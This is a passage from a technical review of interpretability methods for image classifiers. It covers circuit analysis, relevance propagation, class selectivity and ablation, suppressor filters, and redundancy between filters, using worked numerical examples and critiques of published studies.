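Removing just the top four units reduced the first figure to 64.0%. The pattern held across all the classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units left the network close to guessing on that class, while keeping only those 20 lowered its accuracy by less than four points.

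This is much stronger evidence than a ranking alone, because the important units for ski resorts included ones labelled with things found there, such as snow. It supports the readable claim that the network recognises ski resorts largely through a small set of units for snow and similar things. The network also uses these units for other scenes. One class out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points of overall accuracy, so the drop from 53.3% to 52.6% means that accuracy fell on some other scenes too.

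The experiment shows that the units matter for recognizing the class, but it doesn't show that the concepts in their labels are the reason. A unit labelled "snow" also responds, though less strongly, to other things, and removing the unit removes those responses too. Setting the unit to zero only where the photograph shows snow would separate the effect of losing its response to snow from the effect of losing its other responses.

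### Reading a circuit from its weights

Network Dissection treats each filter separately. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also study how filters combine. They call a group of units and the weights between them a circuit, and argue that if we understand the units in two neighbouring layers, we can work out what the weights between them compute. Their main example is InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), a network trained on ImageNet.

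One circuit detects cars from their parts. Unit 447, in a layer called mixed4c, responds to cars and receives inputs from units in the previous layer, including unit 237, which responds to car windows, unit 491, to car bodies, and unit 373, to wheels. The connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the earlier unit is active at a given position, a positive weight there raises the later unit's activation and a negative weight lowers it.

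The window weights are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom. The wheel weights are the reverse. The body weights are positive, especially towards the bottom. The car unit therefore responds most strongly to windows above a body with wheels underneath. A simplified version with three heights and invented weights shows how this works:

```
            windows    body    wheels
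top            2         1       -1
middle         0         1        0
bottom        -1         2        2
```

Suppose each part has an activation of 1 wherever it appears. An upright car has windows at the top, bodywork in the middle and at the bottom, and wheels at the bottom, so the sum is 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7. An overturned car has wheels and bodywork at the top, bodywork in the middle and windows at the bottom, so the sum is −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Both photographs contain the same parts, and each part's map has the same average activation in both. A summary built on these averages would therefore be the same for both photographs, even though the weights give them different sums.

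Two things complicate this kind of reading. The size of a weight means little unless we know how strongly the earlier unit typically activates, because the scale of its activations is arbitrary. And many InceptionV1 layers first reduce their input to fewer channels, apply a ReLU, and then run the larger convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU in between. Suppose the wheel unit feeds one of these channels with a weight of −1, and the channel feeds the car unit with a weight of 2. The product is −2, which suggests that wheels inhibit the car unit. But if nothing else activates the channel, the ReLU keeps it at zero and the wheels have no effect through this route.

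The best evidence for the approach comes from simpler units that respond to curves. Each has a preferred orientation and takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the previous layer. When the two orientations are similar, the positive weights form a curve, so the later unit responds when the earlier one is active at each point along it. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. Olah and colleagues also set the weights by hand according to this description, which is a demanding test of it, and the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones.

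A larger circuit that detects dog heads spans four layers. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, then both feed units that respond to a head facing either way. An importance ranking might include all these units, but it would not show that some suppress others. Removing a unit for left-facing heads also removes its inhibition of units for right-facing heads, so its importance score combines two effects that the weights show separately.

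Olah and colleagues argue that such claims are easy to refute, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They planned to test the dog-head circuit this way, but the essay doesn't report such a test for that circuit or the car circuit. The evidence for the car circuit is therefore the match between its weights and what its units seem to detect.

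A mistake about what one unit detects carries over to the interpretation of the whole circuit. Olah and colleagues note that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could correlate strongly but still differ in important ways. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, which makes their connections much harder to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, there are 25 possible links between meanings but only one set of weights.

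The work is also very slow. Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual units, and their circuits leave out many smaller connections. They concede that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a whole network's behaviour, but they hope that enough statements about circuits will add up to an account of the whole. This is plausible, but it would require a way to find the important circuits first. Importance scores could help researchers choose which units to study.

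### Combining relevance with meaning

Weights show what a unit could contribute, and the contribution to a particular prediction also depends on the image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) combine the two in *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, CRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. In its simplest form, unit i receives

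R_i = Σ_j ( a_i · w_ij / Σ_h a_h · w_hj ) · R_j

where a_i is its activation, w_ij is its weight to unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance that unit j has already received. Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what its inputs contributed. At the pixels, the result is a heatmap.

An ordinary heatmap combines the relevance of all the units. Suppose a car score of 10 divides into 5 for a window unit, 4 for a wheel unit and 1 for a body unit. The heatmap covers most of the car and doesn't show which unit responded to which part. CRP sets the relevance of all but one unit to zero before continuing backwards through the network. If only the wheel unit's 4 is kept, the heatmap should cover the wheels, and its values should add up to about 4. Repeating this for the other two units gives three heatmaps that add up to the original.

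To find what a unit means, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it has the highest relevance for a class, rather than the highest activation. The two sets can be quite different. A wheel unit might respond most strongly to close-ups of bicycle wheels, which tell us little about how the network uses the unit for cars. Selecting by relevance to the car class gives images in which the unit supported that answer. Averaging the unit's relevance over all images of the class gives a global score, and the selected images show what the score refers to.

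The method can also continue from the wheel unit to the layer before and show, for example, how much of its relevance came from a circle detector. This finds connections between units much faster than reading weights by hand. But the numbers are computed without changing the network, and they depend on the rule for dividing relevance. In the simple rule above, if two inputs contribute 5 and −4, which sum to 1, they receive 500% and −400% of the relevance. Practical versions of the rule dampen or separate such cases, and different versions give different shares. It is therefore still necessary to check the results by deleting the units with the highest relevance.

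### Linking named concepts between layers

Recent work tries to describe the whole path from simple concepts to complex ones. *Visual Concept Connectome* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) clusters each layer's activations into concepts and uses gradients to estimate how strongly a concept affects those in later layers. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of named concepts and links individual filters.

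ConceptFlow makes an image of the pattern that a filter has learned and blends it with a photograph. The network processes the blend, and an added module compares the final features with each concept on the list and gives each concept a score. Repeating this over many photographs shows how each concept's score varies when that filter's pattern is present. Mu and colleagues then take two filters in neighbouring layers and calculate the Spearman correlation (a rank correlation) for every pair of concepts, one from each filter. They record a link from the first concept to the second if the absolute value of the correlation exceeds a threshold.

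They tested this on two small networks. One has three convolutional layers and separates even from odd handwritten digits, with 21 concepts ranging from strokes to whole digits. The other has five layers and separates carnivores from herbivores, with 49 concepts. For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" led to "cornered shape", which led to "digit 7". The calculation ignores the weights between filters, so these correlations could come from the images and not the network. Images of a 7 usually contain both a vertical stroke and a corner, so the two scores may rise together whether or not the first filter affects the second.

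The directions of the links are doubtful for the same reason. Most linked pairs of filters had links both from simpler to more complex concepts and the reverse. Mu and colleagues interpret this as communication in both directions that refines the features, but information in these networks passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A correlation has no direction, and we would expect links both ways if the scores mainly reflect which concepts occur together.

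Mu and colleagues test the links by setting the weights between linked filters to zero. In the digit network, removing around 30% of the connections this way reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing. When they removed connections without links instead, accuracy was still around 60% after nearly 95% of them were gone. The linked connections matter more, but removing the same number of random connections in each layer would show how much of the difference depends on where the links are.

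The result for the animal network is less clear because its two classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that gives the same answer to every image scores either 40% or 60%. Removing linked connections reduced accuracy to as little as 40%, which Mu and colleagues argue is worse than guessing and shows damage to the network's ability to reason. The other kinds of pruning ended at about 60%. All of these results could come from networks that always give one answer.

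### Training filters to be legible

ConceptFlow's networks contain a module that ordinary classifiers lack. Zhang and colleagues instead change the filters themselves, so that each one learns something easier to name. They add a term to the training loss that pushes each filter in the top convolutional layers towards one part of one kind of object, without requiring anyone to label the parts.

The term compares a filter's n×n feature map with a set of templates. There is one template for each position where the part could appear, with values

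t = τ · max( 1 − β · d/n, −1 )

where d is the distance from that position, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, τ is a small constant and β is about 4. One more template, for images without the part, has the value −τ everywhere. The fit between a map and a template grows with the sum of their products, position by position. In an 8×8 map, the row through a peak at the third position looks like this, leaving out τ:

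```
template            0   0.5   1   0.5   0  -0.5  -1   -1
head only           0    0    4    0    0    0    0    0     fit:  4
head and leg        0    0    4    0    0    0    4    0     fit:  0
```

A filter that responds to both a cat's head and its leg fits poorly, because the second response falls where the template is negative. On a photograph of another animal, the right template is −τ everywhere, so any response worsens the fit. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates. Mutual information measures how much one can tell from a map about which template applies. Minimising the loss favours filters that respond to one category, in one place per image. During training, each filter's category is the one that currently activates it most.

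The network also multiplies each map by the template for its strongest position and sets negative values to zero, which erases responses far from that position. In the main result, VGG16's average on the stricter version of Network Dissection's score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for six kinds of animal. Zhang and colleagues calculated the score after the erasing step, which an ordinary network doesn't have, so some of the gain may come from the erasing and not from what the filters learned.

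Their second measure avoids this problem because it uses only the position of the strongest activation, which the erasing step does not change. If a filter always responds to the same part, the distance from that position to landmarks such as the head should vary little between images. Across 30 kinds of animal, the variation for VGG16 fell from 0.144 to 0.085 of the image's diagonal. The filters therefore become more consistent, and most of them come to respond to heads.

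The effect on accuracy depended on the task:

| Network | Six animals at once, ordinary | Six animals at once, legible | One animal against others, ordinary | One animal against others, legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 81.9% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 78.2% | 86.1% | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG16 | 89.7% | 91.6% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

VGG16's error rate on the second task more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%, although the losses on that task look small. The gains on the first task are harder to attribute because the legible networks also had an extra convolutional layer. Zhang and colleagues added a comparison with an ordinary extra layer in the 2019 version. They left residual networks out of both versions because residual connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

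In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did use residual networks, and they assign filters to classes instead of parts. They add a table of gates, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of class and filter in the last convolutional layer. In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each feature map by its gate for the correct class before classifying, so filters with a gate near zero contribute almost nothing to that class. A penalty keeps most gates small, but every filter must keep a gate of 1 for at least one class. The other training rounds and the finished network don't use the gates.

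To test the result, Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to the "plane" class from a small gated residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The network could no longer recognise planes. A network trained in the usual way still recognised them after losing the 10% of its filters that planes activated most. This comparison somewhat favours the gated network. Strong activation is a poor guide to importance, so the ordinary network may have kept the filters that mattered most for recognising planes.

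They also examined correlation between filters, measured as the cosine similarity between their weights, not the correlation between their activations. They fixed the gates in advance, giving each of the ten classes six filters of its own and leaving four for all classes to share. They then took the filters that each class activated most and compared them across classes. The average correlation was about half that in an ordinary network, and an AlexNet gave a similar result. A filter that belongs to two classes' groups counts as a pair with a similarity of 1, so the average can also fall simply because the groups share fewer filters. A fall of this kind would still mean that the classes overlap less, but not that the remaining filters have become less alike.

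Gating barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 91.9% with it and 91.7% without. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%, probably because similar classes, such as related dog breeds, benefit from shared filters, which the penalty discourages.

Assigning a filter to a class also doesn't reveal what the filter detects. A filter that activates only for planes might respond to wings or to a particular kind of sky. Zhang and colleagues cite a network that judged whether a person was wearing lipstick partly from the eyes, and a filter devoted to the lipstick class could also respond to the eyes. Part-specific filters are better in this respect, because where they activate shows whether they respond to the mouth.

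The main objection to both methods is that they explain a different network from the one people asked about. If a hospital already uses an ordinary classifier, training a legible one on the same scans doesn't show what the original's filters do, even if both are equally accurate. Li and colleagues found that many middle-layer filters have no close match even between ordinary networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and there is even less reason to expect a match when one network is trained with a new loss term. The objection no longer applies if the hospital replaces its classifier with the legible one, since the filters it can inspect are then the ones making the predictions. But the hospital would have to accept any drop in accuracy on its own scans, which it can't predict from either method's results on animals and everyday objects.

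## Whether correlated filters are the ones the network uses

A hospital that keeps its ordinary classifier would probably begin with the easiest summary to produce, a list of the filters whose activations correlate with the diagnosis. Even with only three filters, such a list can include a filter that the network doesn't use and omit one that it depends on.

Suppose half of a set of photographs show stripes, and half of each kind are bright and half dark. Let z be +1 with stripes and −1 without, and let n be +1 for a bright photograph and −1 for a dark one. Then z and n are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Filter A responds to both stripes and brightness, filter B to brightness alone and filter C to stripes alone. A constant of 3 keeps every activation positive:

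A = 3 + z + n

B = 3 + n

C = 3 + z

The next layer computes a zebra score of A − B, which equals z, and gives C a weight of zero.

| Photograph | A | B | C | Score | Score with B fixed at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Striped, dark | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Plain, dark | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Correlation with the score | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | | |

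B is uncorrelated with the score, but the network can't classify two of the four photographs without it. Deleting C changes nothing, even though C correlates perfectly with the score. B is a suppressor variable, a quantity that is uncorrelated with the output but that the network uses to cancel noise in another quantity. Here it cancels the brightness in A.

For any score s that is a weighted sum of activations, the covariance of filter j with the score has two parts:

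cov(a_j, s) = w_j · var(a_j) + Σ_k w_k · cov(a_j, a_k)

where the sum runs over all the other filters. The first part comes from the filter's own weight. The second comes from other filters that happen to vary with it. For B the two parts are −1 and +1, which cancel. For C they are 0 and 1, so its entire association with the score comes from filter A.

Regressing the score on all three filters at once doesn't solve the problem, because C carries exactly the same information as A − B. A ridge regression with a very small penalty gives A, B and C coefficients of about 1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, so the largest coefficient goes to C, the filter the network doesn't use. The regression in the Hybrid CNN-Interpreter could produce the same error.

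### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why this fails. In its simplest case, one channel records a brain signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only that disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the two weights are equally large even though the second channel contains no brain signal.

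A classifier can even give the larger weight to a channel that, on its own, carries no information about the condition. In another of their examples, the first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels some of it. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, the second at 0.04, and the weighted combination at 0.92.

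Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish the weights w, which extract a signal from the channels, from the pattern a, which describes how strongly each channel carries the signal. For a single extracted signal s,

a = Σ_x w / var(s)

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the zebra example, the weights for A, B and C are (1, −1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0, 1). Apart from the division by var(s), the pattern is just the list of covariances with the score.

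They recommend the pattern for a surgeon deciding where to cut, because the surgeon needs to know which parts of the brain carry the signal. Someone explaining a trained network usually needs the weights. The pattern correctly shows that C carries information about stripes, but not whether the network uses that information. Both kinds of list are useful, but one can't replace the other. Except in the last layer, though, a filter has no single weight to the output, so only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

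### Do selective filters matter more?

The longest dispute over association and use concerns filters that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with a class selectivity index that they adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the filter's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A filter that averages 3 on zebras and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. After a ReLU, the index ranges from 0, when the filter activates equally on every class, to 1, when it activates on only one class.

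The index measures association, so it has the same faults in the zebra example, where A and C both score 0.33 and B scores 0. The index is also a poor measure of how much information a filter conveys about the class. With 1,000 equally common classes, a filter that is on for 500 of them and off for the rest has an index of only 0.33, but it conveys one bit of information about the class. That is almost 90 times as much as a filter that is on for a single class, which has an index of 1. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they got similar results when they repeated their experiments with mutual information.

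Researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured the increase in loss on test images. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, highly selective filters again mattered no more than others.

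Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance and that highly selective units might harm a network. They warned that studying such units, or synthesising images that activate them, could mislead researchers. But they tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or textures, and said their results might not extend to those.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy had hidden the damage to individual classes. They removed units one at a time from AlexNets and small residual networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 scene classes. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded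 to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

Arithmetic explains part of this, since removing a filter that is active for only one of 1,000 classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Such a filter will almost certainly look unimportant on an overall measure. The argument is weaker for the CIFAR-10 network, where each class accounts for a tenth of the images, and it doesn't explain why removing selective filters from that network's early layers did less damage than removing others.

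As with Abbasi-Asl and Yu's lists of extreme classes, some of the damage to the worst-hit class will be noise. Zhou and colleagues had a good control for this. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. This removes a random mixture of units instead of a single unit, but chance affects the measured damage just as much. The worst-hit class lost more accuracy when they removed single units, so at least some of the specialisation belongs to individual units.

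Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, slightly less damage overall. The correlation between a unit's activation and the predicted probability of a class showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues then tested whether such measures could identify the class that removing a unit would damage most. They fitted a simple classifier to units from three AlexNets and applied it to units from two others. The classifier was right 38.3% of the time when given a unit's correlation with each class, 38.1% when given its selectivity, and 38.7% when given its overlap with labelled concepts.

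With 365 classes, 38% is far better than guessing, so association is highly informative about use, although predictions based on it were still wrong more often than right. Some of the errors probably come from units that can be removed with hardly any damage to any class, because which class is hurt most by removing them is largely chance.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, each time adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This is evidence that classes depend on small groups of units, but not that association can find those groups, because Zhou and colleagues chose the units by how much their removal reduced accuracy.

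*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few, and some to none. Later results on overall accuracy were consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) cumulatively removed channels from a trained ResNet-50, and removing the most selective channels first reduced accuracy less than removing channels in random order. Zhou and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the study measured accuracy over all classes.

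### Changing selectivity during training

Removing a filter from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective filters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes this objection to both sides. The other weights developed with that filter present. Several filters may also share a property the network depends on, in which case removing any one of them has little effect.

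They changed selectivity itself by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

The average runs over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, so wide layers don't dominate it. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

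| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from ordinary training |
| 5 | Higher than in ordinary training | About 25% |

Accuracy fell once average selectivity dropped below about 0.10, and even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. A VGG16 lost 0.5% accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of five, and about 1% when it fell by a factor of ten.

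A network could avoid the penalty by storing the same class signals in mixtures of filters. For example, if filters E and F respond to zebras and horses, the sum E + F and a suitably shifted difference E − F carry the same information with lower selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combination of filters with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't merely moved into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This makes sense because the final layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums of those filters.

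The experiment shows convincingly that an image classifier can work without much class selectivity in its filters. The improvement on Tiny ImageNet is weaker evidence that selectivity is harmful, because a penalty can improve accuracy just by making a network fit its training images less closely. Leavitt and Morcos limit their claim to networks that classify images and note that the result could depend on the benchmark datasets.

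*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes more broadly that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand how a network functions. This doesn't follow for a network trained in the usual way. An ordinary AlexNet may depend on its bed unit to recognise youth hostels even if another network could recognise them without one.

The main findings are therefore compatible. A filter's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy will drop when the filter is removed, but a considerably better predictor of which classes will be affected. Networks can also learn to classify well with much less selectivity.

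How useful class association is as a guide also depends on how the network was trained. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes individual filters less selective but increases the information each one carries about the classes. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduced the damage to the worst-hit class, and that dropout, which switches off random channels during training, reduced it much further. Their figure of 38% comes from AlexNets that used neither technique in the convolutional layers, and it may well be lower for a modern residual network.

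### Amplifying filters

More recent studies test whole groups of associated filters. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) store statistics about each part of a network in records called Manifestation Units, which people can search in ordinary language, for example by asking which filters encode "dog". A filter's record includes the classes it responds to and the filters it correlates with, so the answer is based on association. Chouman and colleagues then test whether the retrieved filters affect the network's predictions.

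Their image network is small, with 224 filters in three convolutional layers, and they trained it on CIFAR-10. They define a filter's selectivity using entropy, a measure of how evenly its activation spreads over the ten classes:

selectivity = 1 − H(p) / log 10

where p is the list of the filter's average activations on the classes, rescaled to add up to 1. The formula gives 0 for an even spread and 1 for a filter that responds to one class only. It yields one number per filter and can't by itself say which class the filter belongs to, although the method also requires a ranking of classes. The ranking presumably comes from the average activations.

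For each of the 90 pairs of a source class and a different target class, they took an image of the source and retrieved eight filters whose top class was the target. They multiplied those filters' activations by 30, 50 and 70 in separate trials. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. The success rate over the 270 trials was 76.3% with the retrieved filters, compared with 6.7% with eight random filters and 58.9% with filters chosen by selectivity without requiring that their top class be the target.

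The gap is large, but the random baseline is hard to interpret. Amplifying one set of filters on one image gives one prediction, which can match at most one of the nine possible targets. If the random filters were drawn without regard to the target, their average success rate could not exceed 1/9, or about 11%. A rate of 6.7% would then mean that random filters changed the prediction to another class in about 60% of trials. This suggests that amplifying almost any eight filters this strongly disrupts the network, and that the choice of filters largely determines which class it predicts. Chouman and colleagues instead take the low baseline as a sign that amplification doesn't dominate the network mechanically.

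A successful trial still shows that the chosen filters can raise the target class's score by some route through the network. Filter C in the zebra example would fail the test because its weight is zero, so amplifying it has no effect.

If multiplying a filter's activation by 50 changes the prediction, that doesn't show that the filter matters at normal strength. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.01 to the deer score, and that a photograph's highest score is 0.4 above its deer score. The filter's contribution of 0.01 is too small to affect the prediction, but multiplied by 50 it becomes 0.5, and the prediction switches to deer. Amplifying a suppressor can also be misleading. On the bright, striped photograph, multiplying filter B by 50 changes the zebra score from 1 to −195, which makes brightness look like overwhelming evidence against zebras.

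A gentler intervention would avoid most of this, for example raising each filter only to the highest value it reaches on real photographs. If the prediction still switched, the route from these filters to the prediction would be strong enough to matter in normal use.

### Removing the associated filters

Chouman and colleagues' ablation is better evidence that the network uses the retrieved filters. They took images that the network classified correctly and set the eight filters retrieved for the correct class to zero. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, from 100% to 61.7%, compared with 3.6 points for eight random filters. The gap between retrieved and random filters grew with the number set to zero, from 11.2 points for three filters to 25.3 for five and 34.7 for eight.

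Deer were an exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points. Only 24 filters were selective for deer, against 29 to 57 for the other classes. Chouman and colleagues note that the stored records already showed flatter selectivity for this class. A user could reasonably have expected a weaker effect from that, although one class isn't enough to establish that flatter selectivity predicts one. The paper also gives the number of images per class as 100 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger number is implausible, because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and the network would have had to classify them all correctly.

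The random filters matched the retrieved ones in number, but the comparison is uneven if they differed in how active they were. A filter whose top class is "ship" is by definition fairly active on ships, so setting it to zero removes more signal from a photograph of a ship than zeroing a filter that was barely active there. Some of the 38.3 points may therefore reflect the amount of activation removed rather than its association with the class. Comparing the retrieved filters with others from the same layer that are equally active on ships, but no more active on ships than on other classes, would separate these two effects.

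The same study found a weaker link between association and use in GPT-2, on the name-completion task that Li and Janson used. The components were attention heads, which move information between words. A search of the records selected 30 heads, including five of the seven that earlier research had identified as supplying the name. Restoring the activity of all 30 after disrupting the model recovered 41% of the original effect, compared with 23% for random heads. But no single type of information in the records identified heads with significantly larger effects after Chouman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

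Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, ran a similar test on an audio model, which is a transformer rather than a convolutional network and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They recorded how often each neuron was active on each class of sound, and used entropy to find neurons that were active mainly on a few classes. They then set groups of these neurons to zero and measured how well a simple classifier could still sort the sounds using the model's output.

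Zeroing 22 neurons associated with both angry and happy speech reduced accuracy on those two emotions, as expected if the classifier used the neurons to recognise them. Zeroing 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz instead improved accuracy on country and pop. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the classifier had relied too heavily on these neurons and that removing them corrected some errors. If so, association correctly identified neurons that the classifier used, but not the classes that removing them would most visibly affect.

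Removing the same number of random neurons had no effect on the music task and smaller, scattered effects on the emotions. This control is weak for the same reason as with the ship filters. The selection favoured neurons that were often active on the chosen classes, whereas 26 neurons drawn at random from 36,864 may rarely be active at all.

### When association is a fair guide

The covariance formula from the zebra example gives the condition exactly for a layer that feeds the score directly. If the filters in the layer don't correlate with each other, the second part disappears and

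cov(a_j, s) = w_j · var(a_j)

If the filters in a layer don't correlate with each other, a filter that varies correlates with the score if and only if its weight isn't zero, and the correlation has the same sign as the weight. This rules out B and C. Real filters do correlate with each other, but a table of correlations within the layer shows which ones are nearly uncorrelated with the rest. A filter that correlates with the score and with hardly any other filter is a much better candidate for one the network uses than a filter from a large correlated group.

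Making the variation random also meets the condition. Shah and colleagues did this by deleting random sets of filters before fitting their regression.

How well a filter's association with a class indicates its importance also depends on its layer. Late filters feed almost directly into the class scores, and Zhou and colleagues found units there that mattered to particular classes. An early edge filter may have little association with any class and still be essential, because later filters combine its output with that of many others. Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from late ones, although selectivity is lowest in early layers. Ranking filters by their association with the classes would therefore place many of the most important ones near the bottom.

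For a late layer, association is a sensible way to shortlist filters. In Chouman and colleagues' network, eight filters out of 224 accounted for a large share of the accuracy on most classes, and they were found without any interventions. The researcher should then ablate the shortlisted filters, ideally by replacing their activations with resampled ones, and report the damage to each class as well as the total. The comparison filters should come from the same layer and be about as active on the images as the shortlisted ones. The researcher should also choose filters on one set of images and test them on another.

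Such a test can catch unused filters like C but not suppressors like B, which are never shortlisted. Neither of the 2026 studies removed filters specifically because their association was low. Finding suppressors requires testing some of the filters that correlation leaves out, and a random sample may be enough. If a researcher removes 200 filters from this group at random, one at a time, and no removal does appreciable damage, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1.5% of the group would cause such damage if removed.

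## Whether one filter's importance can be separated from the others

Removing filters one at a time can find suppressors, but it can miss the importance of two filters that do the same job. If the network can use either of them, removing one does no damage, so both look unimportant even though removing both may ruin the predictions.

### Three filters, worked through

Suppose three filters each have an activation of 1 on some image, and the network computes

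score = max(a₁, a₂) + 0.5 · a₃

The full score is max(1, 1) + 0.5 = 1.5. Setting only filter 1 to zero gives max(0, 1) + 0.5, which is still 1.5, and the same is true for filter 2. Setting only filter 3 to zero lowers the score by 0.5. Setting filters 1 and 2 to zero together lowers it by 1.

Filter 1 contributes 1 if it is added before filter 2 and nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Filter 2 gets 0.5 for the same reason, and filter 3 gets 0.5 because it always contributes 0.5.

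Correlation and regression need a dataset in which the activations vary. Suppose filters 1 and 2 are identical on every image, and filter 3 varies independently of them with the same variance. Ridge regression with little shrinkage gives filters 1 and 2 equal coefficients, each about half of what either would get without the other.

| Method | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | What a reader would conclude |
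|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one filter | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Only filter 3 matters |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | All three matter equally |
| Ridge regression | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | All three matter equally |
| Correlation with the score | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 | Filters 1 and 2 matter most |

These numbers are all correct but easy to misuse. For example, someone shrinking the network might delete every filter whose removal causes no drop in performance. Deleting filter 1 causes no drop, but filter 2 then has no back-up, and deleting it as well causes a drop of 1. They would need to measure the scores again after each deletion.

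Activation times gradient has no definite value here, because the maximum has no unique gradient where its two inputs are equal. If filter 1's activation is 1.01 instead of 1, the method gives the three filters values of 1.01, 0 and 0.5. Filter 1 then looks the most important, although removing it lowers the score by only 0.01.

### Back-ups and partners

We can measure how much two filters depend on each other. Let v be the score when only the listed filters are active. The pairwise interaction is

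v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

This is what filter 1 adds when filter 2 is present, minus what it adds when filter 2 is absent. In the example it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If we replace the maximum with a minimum, either filter alone gives 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative interaction means the filters can substitute for each other, and a positive one means each adds more when the other is present.

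With the minimum, removing either filter costs 1, and so does removing both. In general, if only these two filters vary,

cost of removing both = cost of removing 1 + cost of removing 2 − interaction

which gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for the maximum and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the minimum.

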